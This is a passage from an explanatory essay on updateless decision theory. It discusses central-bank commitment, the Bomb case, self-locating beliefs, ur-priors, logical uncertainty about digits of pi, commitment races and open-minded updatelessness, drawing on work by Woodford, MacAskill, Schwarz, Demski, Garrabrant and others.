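Woodford replies that the average depends on imaginary starting conditions. A bank that chose the best numbers for such a rule in its actual situation would choose different ones each time it reconsidered. Blake, Jensen and McCallum avoid this by averaging over all the situations that a rule would produce in the long run. Woodford compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. He also objects that the method judges each rule from different starting conditions, so a rule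 may score better because its starting conditions are easier. But Woodford's own rule is also best for an imaginary start, with no output gap in the previous period. The practical difference is small. With a typical β of 0.99, the two rules differ by 1% in the weight they give to last period's gap.

Whether discretion performs better on average depends on the parameters. McCallum and Nelson (2004), in *Timeless Perspectives vs. Discretionary Monetary Policy In Forward-Looking Models*, found that the timeless approach did at least as well in every case they examined. Sauer found exceptions, for example when β is 0.97, w is 0.25, and a firm has only a 9% chance of being able to change its price in a given quarter. Each of these values is at the edge of the range that economists use. With his other benchmark values unchanged, β would have to fall below 0.839 for discretion to do better, which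 is far too low to be realistic. The losses from starting Woodford's rule at a bad time are therefore a stronger objection to it than its average performance.

*Time Consistent Institutional Design* points out that, in such environments, no policy can be optimal from the standpoint of every period. It proposes a weaker test that a policy can pass at every date. The test rules out options that are worse in specified ways, but it doesn't always select a single policy.

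### How far the analogy with a person goes

A central bank in year 1 is in much the same position as the hitchhiker in town. It has already benefited because others expected it to do something it would now rather avoid, and it can no longer lose that benefit by refusing.

But the economists are mostly asking which commitment a bank should want, and causal decision theorists can give the same answer. The economists don't show that a bank without a commitment would be irrational to act with discretion. Kydland and Prescott write that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", and blame the bad result on the lack of a mechanism that would make future policymakers consider how their decisions affect present expectations. Arntzenius and colleagues similarly defend Eve, who takes every piece of the apple because she can't bind herself.

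A bank also has more ways to bind itself. Different people run it over the years, and a legislature can give all of them the same instructions. It deals with the public again and again, so breaking its rule this year may damage its credibility next year. That is an ordinary causal reason to keep the rule, and the hitchhiker, who will never see the driver again, doesn't have it. (The model of discretion leaves reputation out by assuming that the public doesn't respond to the bank's past conduct.)

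The bank's problem also recurs in the same form every year, so "apply the later condition in the first year too" is a definite instruction. Somebody who faces Newcomb's problem once has no later condition to apply. She can still ask what she would have wanted to commit herself to at some unspecified time in the past, but she can't work out the answer from the model, as the bank can.

Counterfactual mugging shows why removing the starting date is harder for a person. The bank could ignore how likely a shock had been because that probability multiplied both the loss and the gain from its response. An agent who would pay Omega loses $10 if the coin lands heads and gains $100 if it lands tails, so the probabilities don't cancel. She should pay if her prior probability of heads was 0.5 but not if it was 0.95, so she can't apply the rule without knowing which earlier beliefs to use.

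## Should earlier beliefs have authority over a present choice?

Whichever earlier beliefs an agent might use, she needs a reason to act on beliefs that she has since given up. The fruit grower's reason would be that paying for the crew was part of the best policy she could see in the morning. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. By her morning beliefs, the best policy was to pay if the hail hit her neighbour's orchard.
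2. If a policy was best by an agent's earlier beliefs, it is rational for her to do what it prescribes when the occasion comes.
3. The hail has hit her neighbour's orchard.
4. So it is rational for her to pay.

### From the best policy to the act

The claim about the morning follows from arithmetic, because paying was worth $300 on average and refusing was worth nothing. But "best" must mean best among all policies, including any she couldn't have made herself follow. A sophisticated chooser who foresaw that she would keep the money would deny that the policy of paying was ever available to her. The argument therefore depends mostly on the step from a good policy to a rational act.

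In everyday decisions, such as the one about the nets, that step does no harm because the plan and the later choice agree. If the radio named the grower's orchard, she had sufficient reason to use the nets at noon even without a plan, so such cases don't show that a good policy makes the acts it prescribes rational.

Schwarz describes a case in which the best plan prescribes the wrong act. An agent can go through a left door to a transparent box containing $7, or through a right door to a black box and a white box, of which she may take one. A reliable psychologist has predicted which of those two she would take, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. The agent has no idea which one she would take. If she compares whole plans by causal reasoning, "right door, black box" and "right door, white box" are each worth $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. But if she compares only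 the doors, going right is worth about $10, because she would then take whichever box the psychologist predicted.

The agent can be certain that she will follow the plan, and she learns nothing along the way. This counts against the second premise if we rank policies causally, but not if we rank them as UDT does, because the psychologist's forecast then varies with the plan, and going right for the black box is worth about $10.

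### Two people who are alike now

The philosophers Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss reject the second premise for a more general reason. They hold a view called time-slice rationality, on which what an agent ought to believe or do at a given time depends only on her mental states at that time. Her past matters only through its effect on those states.

Suppose two growers, Anna and Beth, are exactly alike in the evening. Both know that the hail hit the neighbour's orchard, and both seem to remember thinking in the morning that the odds were even. Anna's memory is correct. Beth learned at dawn where the hail would fall, but a blow to the head at noon erased this and left her with a false memory. If actual earlier beliefs have authority, Anna should pay, because her policy was worth $300, and Beth should refuse, because hers was worth −$400. Neither can tell which of them she is, so neither can knowingly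 follow this advice. Under time-slice rationality, both should make the same choice.

Hedden also argues that rules connecting a person's attitudes over time depend on facts about personal identity, which may be unclear. If a machine scanned a grower and produced two people from her, we couldn't advise either of them until we had decided whether both were bound by her morning beliefs.

Conditionalization also connects present beliefs to past ones, so Hedden replaces it with a rule about the present. If P is the rational prior and E is all the evidence the agent now has, her probability for any claim H should be P(H | E). Nobody needs to have ever held P. An updateless agent could use the same P to choose her policy, without conditioning it on E. Anna and Beth would then receive the same advice, so Hedden and Moss's principle counts only against timeful updateless rules.

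Demski suggests a related reply: make the prior part of the agent's present state, alongside her posterior. In the evening, Anna and Beth both have the same prior of even odds, so both should pay. This makes the rule timeless, but it also changes what has authority, because Beth pays on the basis of a prior she didn't have in the morning. The rule would also give no advice to a third grower who had forgotten her prior, even if her neighbour had relied on her.

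The reply shows that an agent can consult a prior without looking beyond her present state, but it doesn't explain why she should act on that prior. Her present state may also include a record of what she wanted for dinner last year, which gives her no reason to order the same thing tonight. She needs a further reason to act on the stored prior when she knows that the hail fell next door.

### The Bomb case

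In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill describes a case in which following the best policy would be fatal. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, but put nothing there if it took Left. He makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases.

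A predictor has left a note saying that he predicted the agent would choose Right and so put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect and no later encounters to prepare for.

CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left. UDT also recommends Left if the simulated agent saw the same bomb and note. If the simulated agent had seen an empty box, the agent's policy for seeing a bomb wouldn't have affected the forecast, so UDT would recommend Right.

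Let D be the amount of money that the agent considers as bad to lose as burning to death. Before the forecast, the expected costs of the two policies are

taking Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D;

taking Right: $100.

Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the world produces in a year. If the agent puts D at $10 million, the risk has an expected cost of only $10⁻¹⁷. But once she has seen the bomb, Left costs her D and Right costs her $100.

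The recommendation depends on the predictor's error rate. If the predictor were wrong once in a thousand cases, Left would be the better policy only if D were less than $100,000, so someone who valued her life at $10 million would take Right under UDT as well.

### Objections to taking the bomb

MacAskill defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield, she should choose the act that yields the most. Expected utility matters only when she is uncertain. He adds that people who think nobody is ever completely certain could accept a similar principle for near certainty. Taking Left violates both versions.

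In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reaches a similar verdict about a case with much lower stakes. Suppose somebody can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and will never face such a threat again. FDT recommends refusing, since a reliable blackmailer would probably not have threatened someone who would refuse. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

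He also doubts that agents who follow FDT do better overall. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them, even though he already knows that he exists. FDT agents in his position end up with much worse lives than CDT agents.

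Agents often do better if they refuse blackmail or cooperate. Schwarz thinks we can explain this by changing what agents care about, without changing the decision rule. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay if he uses ordinary causal reasoning. The grower could pay in the evening because she cares about her neighbour. Paying costs her $400 and saves him $1,000, so it is worthwhile if she values a dollar of his at more than 40 cents of her own. She doesn't need to rely on her morning beliefs. But the agent in the Bomb case is alone in the universe, so concern for others provides no reason to take Left.

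### What the defenders answer

Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the agent to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. The loss doesn't show that the bet was a mistake, even when the gambler knows how the dice fell. Similarly, an agent who takes Left follows a strategy that fails once in a trillion trillion cases, and Demski argues that it is unfair to judge the strategy by that case alone.

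The comparison works for the policy but less well for the act, because the gambler has already lost his money, while the agent can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who can see the dice and is free to walk away without paying. If all gamblers could do that, nobody would accept their bets, which is why a policy of paying is valuable. The second premise was supposed to settle whether this gives a gambler a reason to pay on the one occasion when he could leave.

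More generally, Demski answers that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a definite way of putting agents into the situation. The stated error rate in Bomb implies that other outcomes were possible, so he thinks it legitimate to judge policies by their expected utility over all of them. MacAskill had objected to judging choices by a prior. In his example, someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has tasted both and now knows she prefers hummus. Her prior seems to favour avocado. Demski replies that by her prior, the best policy was to eat whichever she turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example, which is like the decision about the nets, but not Bomb, where the policy that is best by the prior requires a choice that is worse by the updated beliefs.

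Nate Soares denies that his side passes up guaranteed payoffs. He holds that the stranded motorist in Parfit's hitchhiker is choosing between paying and dying in the desert, since an accurate driver would have left a refuser there. He suggests considering separately the cases where the predictor was right and where the predictor was wrong. In Bomb, an agent who takes Left finds the box empty and saves $100 if the predictor was right, and burns if the predictor was wrong, which had a probability of only 10⁻²⁴.

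An agent who reaches for Left while looking at the bomb knows that the predictor was wrong. Dividing the problem into cases favours Left only if she ignores either what she sees or what she is about to do when she weights the cases. Soares accepts that one can fairly object to imagining that the motorist would be somewhere else if she refused. But he argues that this is a disagreement about what would happen, and that his opponents can't assume their own answer when they call a payoff guaranteed.

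### Acts and policies as separate questions

MacAskill thinks we can keep much of what is attractive about FDT by evaluating acts and policies separately. A chess player wins by checkmate but usually chooses moves by rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early. Similarly, what makes an act right may differ from the procedure a person should use for choosing acts. He proposes a global expected utility theory, on which the right act, rule or character is the one that maximizes expected utility. In the causal version of this theory, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have, for example because other people can detect it and respond to it.

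The researcher Cole Wyeth likewise treats the theory of actions and the theory of policies as different fields. If they are right, the second premise is false, since a good policy may prescribe an irrational act. We can approve of both the grower's morning policy and her keeping the money in the evening.

But the separation doesn't by itself settle which policy is best in Bomb. The predictor died long ago, so nothing the agent does to her character now can affect his forecast. Global CDT therefore recommends that she now have a character that takes Right. A causal reasoner will find that Left is the better policy only by evaluating it from a time before the simulation. Evaluating a policy, like evaluating an act, thus requires a date for the intervention, and the theory doesn't specify which date to use.

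Demski points out that we can also evaluate the output of the agent's decision algorithm when she sees the bomb. If a different output would also have meant a different result in the simulation, "Left" is the best output, even though Right is the best act. The difficulty is that she can't output "Left" and take Right. MacAskill can answer that someone who asks what to do is asking about acts, but Demski's side would say that this assumes the point in dispute.

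### Updatelessness as a theory of commitment

Another option is to accept CDT or EDT as the theory of rational choice and treat updatelessness as a theory of what to commit oneself to. An agent who has resolved always to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting pays the driver or takes Left because of that resolution. A defender of this view need not claim that these acts are rational, and whether a real person could keep such a resolution when facing the bomb is a question for psychology.

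This reading makes the behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't cover everyone to whom UDT applies. A grower who never made the resolution isn't disloyal if she keeps her $400. Under UDT she should still pay, as should the unconscious motorist.

People who did make the resolution also face a problem. If it works like the automaton Schwarz describes, they have nothing left to decide, and if it leaves them free to change their minds, they need a reason to keep it, perhaps that one should keep promises to oneself. But people seem able to release themselves from such promises, and an agent looking at the bomb would have a strong reason to do so. Someone who thinks she isn't permitted to release herself needs a moral or psychological principle in place of the second premise, and the theory of commitment doesn't supply one.

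### Decisions that work against each other

Demski rejects the idea that acts and policies belong to separate subjects. He defines a decision point as an agent's present beliefs, aims and available actions. That is enough for advising someone standing in front of the boxes, but to test a decision procedure, we also have to know how an agent who uses it could reach that point. He therefore defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a course of events and a utility, possibly with some randomness. The function may apply the procedure at several decision points, including some that a predictor only imagines.

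We can use this definition to check whether a problem gives the agent accurate beliefs about her own situation. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who knows that she follows CDT knows that she will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so the statistics about other smokers are not evidence about her. Demski calls the problem miscalibrated for her, and thinks it is unfair to criticize a procedure for its choices in a situation its users could never be in.

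Demski considers two standards of calibration. The looser one lets a predictor imagine the agent seeing something that isn't there, and updateless agents then do best on average. Under the stricter one, an agent who seems to see a bomb must have accurate probabilities about whether it is real, so she must allow that she may exist only in the predictor's imagination. She may then be able to choose well by her present beliefs. Demski prefers the looser standard because it seems to admit more problems, but he is open to the possibility that the two are equally general.

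His main argument against the division concerns what makes many decisions belong to one agent. The parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. An agent's decisions also share purposes, so good advice shouldn't make them work against each other.

The agent at the red and green buttons illustrates his point. The agent has the same aim on both tries, so a theory that approves of each press of red separately does not serve that aim.

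It is less clear that the grower's decisions conflict. Demski suggests testing for conflict by asking whether some alternative would be better from at least one of the agent's decision points and worse from none. Paying is $400 worse for the grower who knows that the hail hit her neighbour, so refusing shows no conflict under this test. In the Bomb case, taking Left is disastrous for the agent who sees a bomb, and it doesn't help an agent who sees an empty box, because her box is already empty.

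We can condemn these refusals only if we assume that the agent still cares, at each decision point, about how things go on average across possibilities she has since ruled out. Demski doesn't require agents to care about this. He thinks agents may be uncertain about what to value, and that someone who cares only about how Omega's coin really landed may refuse to pay. He says he hasn't fully worked out this view. So far, it supports acting on earlier beliefs only for agents who already care about the possibilities those beliefs left open.

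### Reaching the best policy from present beliefs

An agent may be able to follow the best policy without returning to earlier beliefs if she is unsure where she is. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem never makes mistakes, because he runs a simulation of her. When she faces the boxes, she gives a probability of one half to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes him to put in the $1,000,000. If she isn't, it costs her $1,000. By causal reasoning, taking one box is then better by

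0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines how far this idea extends. "Ex ante" means in advance, and "anthropics" here refers to an agent's beliefs about where and when she is, called self-locating beliefs.

Their method builds on a rule called Generalised Thirding, under which an agent's probability of being in a situation is proportional to the number of times she should expect it to occur. For example, a predictor might toss a coin. After heads he fills the box at random, and after tails he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box, so he is right 75% of the time. The real choice after heads, the real choice after tails, and the simulated choice after tails each occur half a time on average, so the agent gives each a probability of one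 third. Taking one box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

In the general model, a policy is a set of probabilities for the agent's possible acts. The world contains "dependants", such as predictors or twins, and a function for each dependant turns the agent's policy into the dependant's own policy. The policy's value in advance is its expected utility given that she follows it, so a predictor's forecast can vary with the policy, as it does for an evidential reasoner. CDT instead evaluates one act at one point in the problem and assumes that she follows her expected policy at every other point. CDT permits a policy if an agent who expects to follow it would find no other act better.

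How the agent can form suitable beliefs depends on F. If F is a certain kind of polynomial, she can treat the dependant as running a fixed number of simulations of her. If F is merely continuous, she can approximate it with growing numbers of simulations. If F is differentiable, so that it has a well-defined rate of change at each policy, she needn't suppose any explicit simulations. Instead, the more strongly a dependant's policy responds to changes in hers, the more weight she gives to being that dependant, and she allows for how her act would alter its behaviour.

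Cooper and colleagues prove that with these beliefs, CDT permits exactly those policies that satisfy

(rate of change of E[u | π] as π shifts towards a) ≤ 0

for every act a. A policy that is best in advance always satisfies this condition, since otherwise a small shift would improve it. The agent uses causal reasoning and her present beliefs throughout, so her rule is timeless.

However, the condition compares each policy only with its near neighbours, so CDT may also permit bad policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets her first decision before making the second. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both players cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only Dorothea does. Each time Theodora decides, she behaves as if she ran three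 simulations of Dorothea and copied the majority with probability 5/6. There are six simulated choices and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. CDT permits three policies.

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

Her best policy is to cooperate with a probability of 0.88, and her worst is to cooperate with a probability of 0.36. Self-locating beliefs allow her to follow the best policy but don't require it.

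The same method permits both choices in Bomb, if the simulation also sees a bomb and the agent cares what happens to the real person. If she expects to take Right, simulated and real encounters with the bomb are about equally common, so the probability that she is the simulation is about one half. Taking Left would save $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she is real, so she takes Right whenever D is more than about $200. If she expects to take Left, a real bomb would be extremely rare, so she is almost certain that she is the simulation. She then takes Left, because taking Right in the simulation would cause the predictor to plant a bomb, which the real agent would set off by taking Left.

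A selfish agent may not care about the real person if she is the simulation. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that for her, taking Left achieves nothing in the simulation and is fatal outside it. She should therefore take Right, however likely she thinks it is that she is simulated. Another commenter replies that before opening her eyes, she would have preferred to bind herself to taking Left. But she didn't bind herself, and that preference doesn't show that she should act on it now.

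It may also seem odd for an agent to think she could be part of a predictor who runs no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, even if it sees something different. Otherwise, twins wearing different coloured shoes could each rule out being the other, and CDT might no longer permit the best policy.

Their results require each dependant to randomize independently every time it acts, once its policy is fixed, and they show that this assumption is necessary. They also require F to be at least continuous. If a tiny change in the agent's policy can make a dependant's behaviour jump, then in some problems CDT doesn't permit the best policy under any reasonable self-locating beliefs. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, thinks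 that her act there makes the copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no probability to situations that cannot occur.

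## Which earlier beliefs should count?

If an agent should sometimes act on beliefs she no longer holds, it matters which ones, because her earlier beliefs may disagree. When Omega's coin lands heads and Omega asks for $10, she should pay if the beliefs that count give heads a probability below 10/11, and refuse if the probability is higher. This choice of beliefs is easy to miss because most puzzles supply a prior. As Demski points out in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a story in which Omega announces how the coin landed doesn't itself give the coin even odds. Applying UDT to the story requires constructing a prior in which the result is still open and assuming that the agent has it.

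### Four candidates

A programmer finishes a program and starts it at 5:00. At 7:00 the program rewrites its decision rule. At 10:00 Omega asks it for $10 because a fair coin landed heads the night before. The program reasons evidentially, so it has no intervention date and only the choice of beliefs matters. The table compares three sets of beliefs the program might use.

| When the news of heads arrived | Beliefs at the rewrite | Beliefs at the start | Beliefs suited to having no evidence |
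|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| 6:00 | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| 4:00, so the programmer built it in | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

A rule that uses the beliefs an agent had when it last rewrote itself is timeful, like Son of CDT, and its recommendations depend on when that rewrite happened to occur.

Using the program's starting beliefs is less arbitrary, but the rule is still timeful, and the program is limited to what its programmer already knew. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which makes the programmer's standpoint explicit. The program follows the table its creator would have written with unlimited time, listing the best output for every possible input. If Omega's game begins after the programming, the creator would have entered "pay".

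A commenter asks what happens if Omega made its forecast before the programmer started work. A programmer who reasons causally would then write "refuse" into the program, just as a CDT agent who rewrote herself after the forecast would. The commenter calls such a program "timeful" with respect to its coder's beliefs or the time of coding.

The programmer's beliefs also change over time. She reads about the coin at 4:00 and then writes a program that refuses to pay, although at 3:00 she would have preferred one that pays. The same commenter suspects that a consistent rule would go back further, to the beliefs of whoever created the programmer, and that it shouldn't matter which past stages we label "creators", but couldn't turn this into a claim that anyone could prove or disprove. For a human programmer, the chain of creators soon reaches evolution, which never had any probabilities. Another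 commenter objects that a programmer decides with a brain, not a decision theory, so her way of deciding can't be used to judge what makes a program well designed.

We can stop the regress by using an ur-prior, a probability function that nobody ever held. It gives the probabilities suited to an agent with no evidence, like the priors that Hedden and Meacham favour. A rule that uses a fixed ur-prior is timeless, since its choices don't depend on when the news arrived or who built the program.

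However, somebody has to choose the ur-prior. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with an unfamiliar machine that shows heads or tails. One ur-prior treats every bias as equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the agent should pay. Another puts more weight on simple machines that always show heads, so it gives heads a probability of 0.95 and the agent should refuse. Evidence can't settle which is right, because an ur-prior is supposed to come before all evidence.

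An ur-prior also has to take many strange hypotheses seriously, since an agent can't learn that something is true if she starts by giving it no probability at all. Demski shows the danger with Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. Suppose that the ur-prior gives this world a probability of one in a thousand, that the reward is worth $100,000, and that Omega's usual game takes place on Earth. Then the policies are worth

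paying: 0.999 × $45 = $44.96;

refusing: 0.001 × $100,000 = $100.

Under UDT, an agent on Earth should therefore refuse. She may have overwhelming evidence that she isn't among lizards, but she doesn't use it to change these weights.

Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, suggests a different reading of the prior, in which the weights on possible worlds are part of the agent's preferences. If what she wants in each world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, the weights work like probabilities. If it does, she needs a single utility function over what happens in all the worlds together. For example, someone who wants a poem to survive in at least one world cares much less about saving it in a second world once it is safe in the first.

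On this reading, the agent pays Omega if she cares about the tails world more than a tenth as much as the heads world, and she isn't deferring to old beliefs when she does. A comment under Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) similarly describes probabilities in UDT as a "caring measure". Someone who cares only about the world where the coin landed as it actually did will refuse, even if her ur-prior gave heads and tails equal chances. The drawback of this reading is that evidence can't show an agent's weights to be mistaken, so there is little we could say to persuade an agent whose weights lead her to obey the lizards.

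By the definition used here, the preference reading makes the rule timeless, because the rule then depends on the agent's present aims. But those aims can themselves refer to a date. One commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes the successor of a CDT agent as having an ideal decision theory and a peculiar preference for $1,000 in Newcomb problems set before a certain midnight in 2060. Another replies that this is a step backwards, because if we can reinterpret every loss as a preference, we can no longer say that anybody loses. This is a good objection, because moving the date from the rule into the utilities changes the rule's classification but doesn't explain why anyone should care about that date.

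### A digit of pi in place of the coin

An agent can also learn facts by calculating, and it is harder to find a principled way to set these facts aside. Suppose a stranger names a very large number n, so that Omega can't choose a convenient one, and Omega calculates the nth decimal digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $10. If it is even, Omega gives $100 to an agent who would have paid on hearing that it was odd. An agent who can't calculate the digit considers odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 for her, as with the coin. If she later calculates that the digit is odd, she should refuse according to CDT and EDT, but pay according to UDT applied with her beliefs from before the calculation.

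Now let n be 5. Pi begins 3.14159, so the digit is 9 and Omega asks for $10. A program that came with a table of pi's first thousand digits was never unsure about this digit, so it has no earlier uncertainty to return to, either at its start or at any later rewrite.

An ur-prior that obeys the usual rules of probability leaves no uncertainty about pi's digits, because those rules give every mathematical truth a probability of 1. Pi's fifth decimal digit is odd in every possible world, whereas a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. Under such a prior, paying only loses $10. The same is true for the trillionth digit if it is odd, even though hardly anyone knows whether it is.

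| | Beliefs before learning the result | Ur-prior that obeys the usual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, landed heads | Pay | Pay |
| Distant digit of pi, found to be odd | Pay | Refuse |
| Digit the agent always knew was odd | No such beliefs | Refuse |

We could accept this difference and let an agent set aside what she has learned from observation but never what she has learned from mathematics. Then she would never need to protect a policy from the results of her own thinking. But before calculating a distant digit, she could expect to gain $45 by binding herself to pay, so she would want to change this rule.

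The alternative is a prior that leaves some mathematics uncertain, and then we have to decide how much. Keeping the digit out of the agent's observations isn't enough, because she might calculate it while working out which policy is best.

### Letting a limited stage choose

Scott Garrabrant proposed using computing power to set the boundary. An early stage of the agent, with a small computing budget, chooses the program that a later stage will run with a larger budget. The early stage can use any mathematical fact it can work out within its budget. The later stage can work out harder facts, but the program already specifies how to respond to them.

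Suppose that the early stage can't calculate the digit and the later stage can. Besides playing Omega's game, the agent will win $5 for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even. By the early stage's beliefs, three of the programs it could choose have these values:

| Program for the later stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Calculate the digit, answer correctly, refuse Omega | $5.00 |
| Guess the answer, pay Omega if asked | $47.50 |
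| Calculate the digit, answer correctly, pay Omega if asked | $50.00 |

The early stage wants the later one to know the digit. It only wants the decision about paying not to depend on it.

A policy usually consists of instructions for different observations. Here the observations are the results of calculations, so one program can carry out the calculations and then produce the act, and choosing a policy amounts to writing that program. In Garrabrant's view, being updateless about mathematics is the same as building a successor. He concludes that any agent that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself is already in the position he describes, because its later version follows a policy that the earlier version chose before doing the difficult calculations.

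If this is right, the doubts about trusting a successor apply here too. Garrabrant leaves open which decision procedure the early stage uses. If it uses CDT, the later stage will behave like Son of CDT. The rule is also timeful, since its advice depends on which stage chose and what that stage had already calculated. For example, a program that knew the fifth digit of pi from the start will refuse to pay when Omega uses that digit.

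### The race to commit first

Dai had proposed a similar theory in 2011, which he called UDT2. He replied to Garrabrant that nobody knows how much thinking to give the early stage. If it gets too little, its probabilities for mathematical claims will be unreliable, and it may choose a terrible policy. If it gets too much, it may take account of facts that weaken its bargaining position.

More knowledge can hurt because a rival's commitments may be mathematical facts. A program that works out a rival's demand from its code before choosing its own policy may give in, as the CDT agent's successor did when it offered $9.99 out of $10. If the program had instead committed to rejecting anything below $5 before studying its rival, a rival that was still undecided and could predict this would do best to settle for an even split. Each program therefore does better if the other has to take its policy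 as given. Dai feared that people building such programs would compete to shorten the early stage, even though they would otherwise want their programs to think for longer.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this as a general danger for consequentialists, meaning agents who choose actions for their consequences. They want to commit as early as possible, because a commitment can influence anyone who learns about it, but committing too early can be disastrous. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. The first to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve.

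Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves for the other, and nothing if the other swerves for her. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already thrown out her steering wheel. She also expects that if she waits, the other will throw hers out first and she'll have to swerve. Throwing out the wheel now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, compared with 1 for waiting. So both drivers throw out their wheels, crash, and lose 10 each. Both calculated correctly, but from a hasty estimate.

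Updateless agents don't have to avoid information. A driver can look at the other car and still drive on, if that is her policy. She becomes vulnerable when she lets her action depend on what she sees, and she has to decide whether to allow this before she knows what she'll see. She can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to ignore. If that decision depends on the facts, a rival who can predict it can exploit it too.

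### Updating when nothing is lost

Demski and colleagues call the prior of a limited reasoner "terrible". They start from logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before working them out. It requires that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit these probabilities. This requirement improves the agent's beliefs in the long run but leaves the early ones almost unconstrained. Early on, the agent might be 99% sure, for no good reason, that the trillionth digit of pi is odd, and it would then choose a program that refuses to pay.

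One proposed remedy is to look for priors that make the agent act as if it had updated whenever it loses nothing by doing so. UDT already treats ordinary observations this way, as in the version of counterfactual mugging with sample flips, and the aim is for it to treat the results of calculations the same way. The agent could then use its improved estimate of the digit to answer the $5 question, but still ignore it when Omega asks for money.

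Such a condition must specify what counts as observing the result of a calculation. An agent that thinks for longer changes many of its beliefs without learning any single sentence that explains the change. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole belief state as the observation, so a policy assigns an act to every such state. But a sentence that lists all the probabilities in a belief state is far longer than any sentence the agent has assigned a probability so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat modified logical induction to constrain the probabilities of such long sentences, so that changes of belief can again be interpreted as Bayesian updates.

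The agent must also be able to judge what would happen if it responded in a particular way to some future state of belief. Demski and his co-authors suggest two further requirements. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an agent that believes a generalization should believe its instances to the same extent, including very long ones. They conjecture that some version of these requirements would let UDT 1.0 work for limited reasoners and would lead to a theorem about when such reasoners trust their later selves. Their 2025 theorems don't establish this. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier produced a version of UDT for logical induction, but Demski and his co-authors say it isn't a very good one.

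Even if the conjecture is true, the agent will still use its prior to judge whether updating would lose anything. In the Lizard World example, the prior mistakenly implies that it would, so letting the agent update when its prior implies no loss doesn't help.

### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also be bad because it leaves out a possibility. Conditionalization can't repair this, because it only moves probability among hypotheses that the agent has already thought of. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when she thinks of a new hypothesis.

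In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who can predict her perfectly and who moves first. He drives on if he expects her to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to drive on. With the same payoffs as before, her best policy is to drive on whatever he does. But then she sees him drive on, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that he might be a "crazy" driver who never swerves.

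A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new idea and keeps to her policy. An open-minded one asks what prior she should have had at the outset if she had thought of this possibility, and follows the best policy by that prior. Let p be the prior probability that the other driver is crazy. The policy of always driving on is worth −10 × p. The policy of swerving when he drives on is worth −1, because a normal driver will foresee it and drive on too. Alice should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10, so she should swerve if she decides that p should have been 1/2.

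| Alice's approach | Against the normal driver | Against the crazy driver | Average at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded Alice does better on average, but the normal driver can exploit her. He knows that if he drives on, she'll start to worry about crazy drivers and swerve. She would have done better against him if she had never thought of crazy drivers. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever changing it would allow this kind of exploitation. Here that version drives on, so it gets the same results as the closed-minded Alice. They show that no approach can always be both unexploitable and best by the revised prior. They prefer the version that is best by the revised prior, since Alice now thinks that p should have been 1/2.

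The revised prior may be one that nobody has held. The rule is still timeful because Alice judges policies as of the moment she became updateless, and her calculation still includes whatever she had observed by then.

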